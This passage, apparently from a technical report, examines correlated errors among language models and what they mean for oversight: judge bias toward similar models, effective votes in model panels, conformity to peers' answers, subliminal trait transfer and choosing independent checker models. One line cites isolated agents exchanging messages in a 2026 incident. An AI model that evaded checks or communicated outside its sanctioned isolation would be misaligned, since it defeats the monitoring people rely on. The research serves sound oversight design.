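Both models in the correlated pair from the first section were 80% accurate on four-option questions, and they agreed on 79.2% of them. Equally accurate independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3%, so CAPA is (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.40. The table compares this pair with three others that are also 80% accurate.

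| Pair of models | Same answer when both are wrong | Correlation of errors | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong no more often than chance, but always with the same answer | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, with random wrong answers | 33% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The correlated pair | 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first measure leaves out how often the models fail together, and the second leaves out which wrong answers they choose. CAPA reflects both, but a CAPA score alone can't show which of the two raised or lowered it.

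CAPA can also use the probabilities that models give to each option. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49% on a yes-or-no question, they choose different answers although their predictions are almost the same. In this version, $a_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. A low value doesn't prove that the models differ, because two identical models that give the correct option 80% on every question and divide the rest evenly among the other options have a CAPA of 0.

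All three measures require labels, so a supervisor can calculate them on a benchmark but not on the questions for which nobody has answers.

### Sixty per cent agreement on wrong answers

The 60% in the correlated pair comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, though, so even models that erred independently could agree more often than random choice predicts.

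Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. The table gives the change in percentage points associated with each feature.

| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| One model is one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| Further change if both are | +2.6 | +2.3 |

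On HELM, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts 74% agreement on wrong answers if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. The figures for Hugging Face are 45% and 39%.

These features explain 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. Some pairs were far more alike than their public descriptions suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

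### When a model grades other models

Developers often use one model as a judge of others. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge then marks an answer as correct whenever it matches, including when both are wrong, and marks it as incorrect if only the other model is right. The error in a model's score is therefore

$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = \text{share with the same wrong answer} - \text{share where only the model is right}.$$

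Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy grades a model with 60% accuracy on four-option questions, marking an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. If their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer to 1.3% of questions, and only the model is right on 6%. The model then scores 55.3%, almost five points too low. If they instead give the same wrong answer to 4.2%, and only the model is right on 3%, the model scores 61.2%, slightly too high. A perfect model would score 90%, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 10% of questions that the judge gets wrong.

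In the leaderboard data, judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Scores from such a judge therefore understate the gap between weak and strong models.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias in judges that assess each answer directly. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used CAPA to measure each model's similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

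The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but stayed statistically significant for every judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models if that judge makes similar mistakes.

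### Learning from a model that knows different things

Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task, then used its answers on new examples to train a larger model, the student. The averages below cover 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks with two possible answers.

| | Accuracy |
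|---|---|
| Student before training on the supervisor's labels | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels instead | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The student outperformed its supervisor, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The usual explanation is that the labels only specify the task, which the student then does using knowledge it already had. Goel and colleagues tested whether the student also learns facts from the supervisor, and evidently it learns some. They looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly, compared with about 12% of the questions that both other models got wrong.

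Students gained most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The researchers excluded three other supervisors because they were less accurate than the students on some tasks and made the students worse. The results therefore provide little evidence about supervisors that are less accurate than their students. Learning from such supervisors is the harder problem when models exceed human ability.

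### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. The panel's nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven developers. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

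To convert correlation into an effective number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics by Leslie Kish. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

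The formula describes averages and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only when all judges have equal error variances. Voting can still help when the effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members.

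All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the judges disagreed.

Kohli also tested whether a better way of combining the votes would help. The table adds another set of sentence pairs, a task where judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two chatbot answers. Weighting votes by accuracy and picking the best judge both require labels.

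| | Sentence pairs, set 1 | Sentence pairs, set 2 | Explanations | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on the explanations. When most judges make the same mistake, changing the weights helps only if the few that are right get most of the weight.

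Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred human answers to each question. These panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the first three tasks, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models. But the most common human answer was also the answer key, so if most people misread a sentence, their misreading counted as correct and a model that read it properly counted as wrong. The comparison therefore leaves out the mistakes that people share most widely and makes human errors look more independent than they are.

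### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions written and checked by lawyers and law students. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which comes from pairs of models.

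The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%, so here too it gave some protection against choosing a bad model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the models collectively "know" the answers but that voting fails to recover them. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

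### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

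*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) extends the comparison to frontier models, the most capable ones available. On RewardBench, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. The average was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a less accurate open-weight one. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because models with unequal error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors. If one model errs on 5% of questions and another on 25%, the correlation can't exceed 0.40, even if the weaker model makes every error the stronger one makes.

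Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models doesn't show the trend, but it is too small to be strong evidence against it. The shared errors were confident. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude models' samples agreed on the answer.

Stronger models' errors can be more correlated without the models sharing more mistakes. Suppose every model picks the same wrong option on 10% of four-option questions. On the other 90%, weaker models err 30% of the time and stronger ones 5%, independently and with random wrong answers.

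| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 63% | 85.5% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| CAPA | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 70% | 99% |
| Questions with a shared wrong answer | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 22% | 11% |

All three measures of shared error rise sharply because the stronger models have stopped making unrelated mistakes, not because they share new ones. Their agreement is also more reliable than before, with half as many wrong answers among those they agree on, but it is less reliable than their accuracy would suggest. If two models with 85.5% accuracy made errors independently, fewer than 1% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

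Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer on the Colombian test. The strongest models formed a tight cluster even though they came from different companies. Accuracy alone could produce this cluster, because two independent models with 87% accuracy would agree on 76% of four-option questions, while two with 58% accuracy would agree on 40%.

### What controls for difficulty can settle

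The traps in this example are an extreme case of varying difficulty, which also makes independently written programs fail together. Kohli tried to remove this effect by sorting questions into three groups according to how much the human labellers disagreed. If judges had erred independently within each group, the majority vote on the first set of sentence pairs would still have been about 94% accurate. Differences between the groups explained only 7% of the 22-point shortfall, or 14% with ten groups instead of three. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation, but this method would not detect questions that are easy for people and hard for every model.

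*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) instead estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the probability of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. On data from HELM and Hugging Face, allowing questions to differ in difficulty reduced the excess correlation between models. The amount of excess therefore depends on what one expects of independent models. But if every model has learned the same misconception, the method will classify the question as difficult, and the shared mistake will no longer count as excess correlation.

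Goel and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by how many models answered it correctly. Models were about equally similar at most difficulty levels and slightly more similar on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain why stronger models are more alike. However, they averaged over weak and strong models at each level. To rule out difficulty, they would have had to find that stronger models are more alike even on equally difficult questions.

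Questions that are hard for every model and misconceptions that all the models share produce the same record of wrong answers. None of these controls can separate the two, so someone has to examine the questions to tell them apart.

### Flawed questions and disputed answers

A faulty answer key can also make shared right answers look like shared mistakes. Questions with wrong keyed answers could account for a larger share of apparent errors when the models are more accurate.

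In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed five questions, and for each of the next five, only one model was right. Manrique and colleagues examined these ten and found that two referred to a document the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". They classed another as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine. Two others were closer to real traps, because the correct option was "both" or "none" and the models tended to choose a more specific one. Most of the ten are therefore poor evidence of a shared misconception. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 questions, so at least 19 of its errors were on questions that two or more other models answered correctly.

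Faulty answer keys mattered less in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of up to 0.83 between their errors on individual questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. In one comparison, averaging the answers of 15 models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas it would have reduced independent biases by a factor of almost four.

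When the answer key is the majority human opinion, models may share a different interpretation rather than a mistake. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs in the main test. About half of their wrong answers on these pairs were "contradiction", although this was the human answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. The models may have applied a stricter definition than the human labellers. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and raised the correlation to 0.46, which would fit this explanation. But a different definition can't explain everything, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

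Forecasting avoids the problem of human opinion because events determine the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training were excluded. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the correlation also counts bad luck as shared error. If two ideal forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points, although neither made a mistake. The forecasts show that the models reach similar conclusions, but not how much of the 0.77 comes from mistakes a better forecaster would have avoided.

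## What makes two models independent enough to check each other

A second model is a useful check if it does not repeat the first model's mistakes, whatever else the two have in common. Suppose a pharmacy uses model A to calculate doses and is choosing between two models to check it. On 1,000 questions with known answers, A makes 30 errors. Model B comes from the same company, writes in the same style and agrees with A on 97% of the questions, but repeats only 2 of the 30 errors. Model C comes from another company and agrees with A on 90% of the questions, but repeats 18 of the errors. Comparing A's answers with B's would expose 28 errors and raise 2 false alarms, while comparing them with C's would expose 12 errors and raise 88 false alarms.

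A supervisor therefore needs to measure what share of the first model's errors the second repeats, counting only errors that matter for the task. Of the two pairs of 80%-accurate models in the first section, the pair with independent errors has a share of 7% and the pair with correlated errors has a share of 36%. A checker may repeat few errors in arithmetic and many in law, so a result on one task is a poor guide to another. Knowing how two models were made can't replace this measurement, but it can help a supervisor guess which pairs will check each other poorly.

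### A common base model

Many models are fine-tuned copies of the same base model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models, which score texts by how much people would like them. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more than those from runs with different random seeds. When two reward models from different runs each chose the best of 16 texts, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run also tended to overrate the text that one of them had ranked first.

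*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, then fine-tuned them all on one task. Their accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Fine-tuning the same base model again with the examples in a different order usually changed little, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. Copies of one base model may therefore do well or badly together on unfamiliar inputs, even if developers fine-tune them separately. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the copies get the same inputs wrong.

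### Training on another model's output

*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student also learns the teacher's mistakes. They trained teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their answers, an error the students almost never made at first. Students that then trained on the teachers' answers made the error about as often as the teachers did.

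In a newer form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The effect on the student's error rate depended on how the student used the scores. One method moves the student towards the teacher's choice at each token, and it raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. The other adjusts each token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so it hardly affects behavior the student almost never shows, and it raised the error rate by less than 0.05 points.

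The second method only delays the problem. With five times as many steps, three of eight runs of one student picked up the error. When that student already made the error in about 0.1% of its answers, 42 steps were enough. The error was also easy to miss because the student made it when sampling answers at random but not when always choosing the most probable token. Tests of a distilled model as a checker should therefore also include sampled answers.

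A teacher model can influence a student even if the teacher's output contains no visible trace of that influence. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when training could make only very restricted changes to it, and 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different ones. These experiments passed on a preference rather than a factual error, but they suggest that removing visible mistakes from a teacher's output may not make the student independent.

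### Text, architecture and human feedback

There is less direct evidence about the ingredients that models from different companies share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlapping internet text, similar architectures and similar human feedback explain why models from three companies make correlated forecasting errors, but it tests none of these explanations. Kim and colleagues' regression linked a shared company or architecture to more shared wrong answers, but models that share either one often have other things in common too.

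*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models on the same text with the same architecture, changing only the starting weights or the order of the text. Either change alone gave most of the benefit of combining models, and changing the order helped slightly more. So models with the same text and design still make partly different errors. However, the study measured how well the models predicted text on average, which can improve even if they all still get the same fact wrong.

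*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) groups ensembles by how closely their members are related. In some ensembles, the members differ only in their random seed, while in others they differ more substantially in training data, training procedure or architecture. This design can test whether less closely related models are more independent, but it can't show which kind of difference matters because the second group mixes several.

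Human feedback could plausibly lead different models to make the same mistakes. If raters at two companies prefer a confident guess to an admission of uncertainty, both companies' models may learn to guess on the same questions. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, could also push different models towards similar solutions. Nobody has measured either effect well, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that either is absent.

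### The same prompt or document

Two models that read the same report will probably both repeat a wrong figure in it, even if their training was very different. The oil-drop experiments carried the same risk, because a wrong value for the viscosity of air would affect every measurement that used it. A benchmark won't reveal this, because the error is in the report. An operator can look for it by giving each model a different source for the same fact, or by rewording the question for one of them, and checking whether they still agree.

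### Seeing another model's answer

Models that would have made different errors can still make the same one if they see each other's answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked each of 23 open-weight models questions without showing it any other answers, then asked again after showing it answers attributed to other models. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed to the wrong answer shown.

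| Answers shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four identical wrong answers with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which are easily changed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that the models had kept after seeing one wrong answer. After seeing four wrong answers, the models still changed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Less accurate models were easier to sway, but a model's size made no difference.

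These rates are high enough to cancel the benefit of using independent models. On 16% of questions, the first model in the independent pair of 80%-accurate models is wrong and the second, working alone, would be right. If the second changes 36.5% of those correct answers when given the first's answer, as on GPQA, shared errors rise from 1.3% of questions to 7.2%, the same as for the correlated pair.

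Newer models also conform to others' answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in a missing word 100 times, then chose between words after reading that other participants had all picked its less preferred word. With ten participants, the share of answers giving that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had often produced the word itself, by 30 points if it had never produced the word but the meaning was nearly the same, and by zero if the meaning was very different.

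Several words could fit the task, so it had no wrong answers in the usual sense, and switching between two good words did no harm. The pattern is still worrying for a supervisor, because the errors that most need a second opinion are usually plausible. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect, and a single participant shifted answers between the model's own words by 22 points.

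Labels on the other participants also affect how often a model adopts their answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the answers had no labels, 16.7% when they came from the model's own group, and 7.6% when they came from another group. Even calling the groups "blue" and "green" had an effect. When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from the other group didn't help, and conformity rose to 21.4%.

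Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept correct answers from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo found that the strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect, helped it keep an additional 7.9% of its correct MMLU answers when peers were wrong, but reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing right ones by 15.3 percentage points. Asking the model to reason first improved both figures on MMLU subjects where it could work out the answer, but not on GPQA or SimpleQA. Asking models whether they were influenced doesn't replace preventing that influence. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Qwen2-72B tended to deny conforming and rarely changed its answer when questioned.

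A supervisor can avoid this trade-off by recording every model's answer before any model sees another's. The models can discuss the question afterwards, but only their first answers should count as separate evidence. The separation has to be enforced technically, since supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, which Soffer and colleagues cite as a reason to study conformity.

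### An error floor that more models can't lower

Even models that answer separately can share so many errors that adding more of them stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the limit for yes-or-no questions. In their model, every language model j gets a score on each question,

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

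and answers wrongly if the score falls below a cut-off. U is how easy the question is for all models, and $\xi_j$ is model j's own luck. Both follow a standard normal curve. The *latent correlation* ρ sets how much of the score the models share, and the cut-off is chosen to give each model the right accuracy, α.

With enough models, the individual luck averages out but U does not, so the vote is wrong on every question that more than half of all models get wrong. The error rate of an unlimited panel is therefore

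$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a point. For an accuracy of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.4, $\Phi^{-1}(0.2)$ is −0.84 and $\sqrt{0.4}$ is 0.63. Their ratio is −1.33, and 9.2% of the curve lies below that. One model is wrong on 20% of questions, and no number of similar models can get below 9.2%.

| Latent correlation | Lowest possible error with 80%-accurate models |
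|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.0% |
| 0.40 | 9.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% |
| 0.90 | 18.8% |

The latent correlation between two models is higher than their error correlation, the measure used in the previous section. At a latent correlation of 0.4, two of these models are both wrong on about 7.6% of questions, an error correlation of 0.23. The correlated pair's error correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.75, at which even a panel of unlimited size removes less than a fifth of the errors.

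Turkmen and colleagues measured an average latent correlation of 0.55 among 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.90 on film reviews. The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Real models vary on both counts, so a carefully chosen panel can do better than a random one.

### Choosing models that add information

If errors were independent, the best panel of five would simply be the five most accurate models. With correlated errors, a weaker model may add more. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose answers give the most new information about the truth. If errors follow the same pattern on yes and no questions, their formula for the gain from adding model j to a panel S simplifies to

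$$H(X_j \mid X_S) - H(E_j \mid E_S).$$

H is entropy, X stands for answers, and E records which answers are wrong. The first term is large when the panel's answers don't help predict the new model's. The second term subtracts the part of this unpredictability that comes from random error. A copy of an existing member scores zero on both terms, so it adds nothing. A model that flips a coin scores 1 bit on each, so it also adds nothing, even though its answers are as hard to predict from the panel's as possible.

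On MedMCQA, the rule chose two OpenAI models and then one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families. Choosing by accuracy alone gave four OpenAI models in a row. Latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The rule's five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the panel chosen by accuracy. A third method rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity in answers. It added models with only 66% to 67% accuracy early on, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

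The improvement is small given that it takes four extra models. The best single model was wrong on about 16.9% of the same questions, so the extra models removed roughly one error in 28. On MMLU, six models chosen by the rule had an error rate of 14.1%, against about 15% for the best model alone, but using all 13 available models raised the error rate to 17.1%. The method for combining votes had to learn what each pattern of answers meant, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns. With only 8,000 labelled questions, many patterns were rare or never appeared.

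These experiments measured the accuracy of the combined answer. A panel that hardly improves on its best member may still help flag that member's errors, but a supervisor would have to measure this separately.

### Can unlabelled text show which models fail together?

Labelled questions are scarce, so a way to find independent models from ordinary text would be valuable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one using file compression. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. If two answers share many patterns, a program can compress them together into little more space than one of them needs. For answers x and y with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the *compression distance* is

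$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where C(xy) is the size of both together. If the answers take up 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,700 together, the distance is 700/1,200, or 0.58. Answers can also look far apart just because they use different characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled text did not predict.

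They then tested the same models on ten sets of benchmark questions. For each pair, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and measured the share, o, in which both gave the same wrong answer. They compared o with e, the share expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. They corrected for chance using the same formula as CAPA, (o − e)/(1 − e).

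Pairs of models whose text differed more failed together less often. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between text distance and joint failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four.

A correlation of −0.216 explains about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, so the distance is a poor guide to any particular pair. On average, though, the measure of joint failure fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant fifth. Even those distant pairs shared errors more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a panel.

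Models whose answers look different may still fail together. Among the other measures tested, the difference in meaning between two models' answers had almost no relationship with joint failure once accuracy was taken into account. Compression distance without the shuffling correction was weakly associated with more joint failure, so choosing the models whose answers look most different by that measure could make a panel slightly worse. The corrected distance might help shorten a list of candidates, but a supervisor who has labels should count shared errors directly.

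### A procedure for choosing checkers

A supervisor who has some labelled questions can put this evidence to use as follows:

1. Collect labelled questions as close as possible to the real task, and include the kinds of error that would do the most damage. Check the answer key wherever several models agree against it.
2. Run the main model and every candidate separately, with sampled answers. Record which of the main model's errors each candidate repeats and how many false alarms it would raise.
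3. Choose the candidate that exposes the most errors at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Then add the one that exposes the most of those still hidden.
4. In use, ask each model in a new session, without the others' answers and, where possible, with different source documents. Save the answers before any discussion.
5. Repeat the measurement whenever a model, a prompt or a source changes. A new version may have trained on another panel member's output.

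Step 3 can favour a checker that looks weak on its own. Suppose the main model makes 100 errors, of which candidate A exposes 70, B exposes 65, and C exposes 40. If A already exposes 60 of the errors that B exposes but only 15 of those that C exposes, adding B to A brings the total to 75, while adding C instead brings it to 95.

The procedure requires more labelled questions as the main model improves. A model with 80% accuracy makes about 100 errors on 500 questions. If a checker repeats 36 of them, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good checker from a bad one. A model with 98% accuracy makes only about 10 errors on the same 500 questions, and the standard error is about 15 points. The supervisor would need 5,000 labelled questions for the same precision.

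Choosing among candidate models can't expose an error that all of them make. If the labelled questions reveal such errors, the supervisor needs a different kind of check, such as running a program or looking up a record. If nobody can label questions like those in the real task, the supervisor has to measure shared errors on easier questions and assume that the models will be as independent on the harder ones.

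## Training models to disagree

If every available model makes the same mistake, a developer can try to train one that doesn't, but repeating ordinary training may not work. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Five more classifiers trained on the same images could easily learn the same rule, and all six would then agree that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is healthy.

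Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their labels, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. When tested on digits with random colours, the networks were right only 12% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary training had not found a network that relied on shape.

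### The ambiguity decomposition

Differences between models can also help when the goal is to combine their answers. For numerical predictions and squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much. If m models predict $f_1, \dots, f_m$, their average is $\bar f$ and the truth is y, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

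The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar f$. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the *ambiguity*. The result follows from writing each member's error $f_i - y$ as $(f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

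For example, suppose two members predict 4 and 8 when the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Both predictions are 2 away from their average of 6, so the spread is 2² = 4. The ensemble's squared error should therefore be 5 − 4 = 1, which matches (6 − 5)² = 1.

Measuring the spread requires no labels, and the members' average error is always at least as large as the spread. This bound is the numerical counterpart of the rule that two models' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. As with that rule, a small spread doesn't show that the error is small.

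More spread improves the ensemble only if the members' average error rises by less than the spread does. Predictions of 2 and 10 have a spread of 16 instead of 4, but their average error is 17 instead of 5, so the ensemble's error is still 1. Krogh and Vedelsby encountered this trade-off when they trained five networks on 200 examples and withheld a different 40 from each. The ensemble performed about the same as one whose members had all 200 examples. Results in their other experiments varied with the set-up.

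### Why majority votes are different

Majority votes have no equally simple identity. Consider three models that answer a yes-or-no question with two votes for yes and one for no. If the right answer is yes, the models' average error rate is one third and the majority is right, so voting reduces the error to zero. If the right answer is no, the average error rate is two thirds and the majority is wrong, so voting raises the error to one. The models disagree equally in both cases, but voting has opposite effects on the error.

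*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other way of combining the answers avoids this problem. When answers count only as right or wrong, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the true labels, so a developer who increases disagreement without labels can't know whether the vote will improve.

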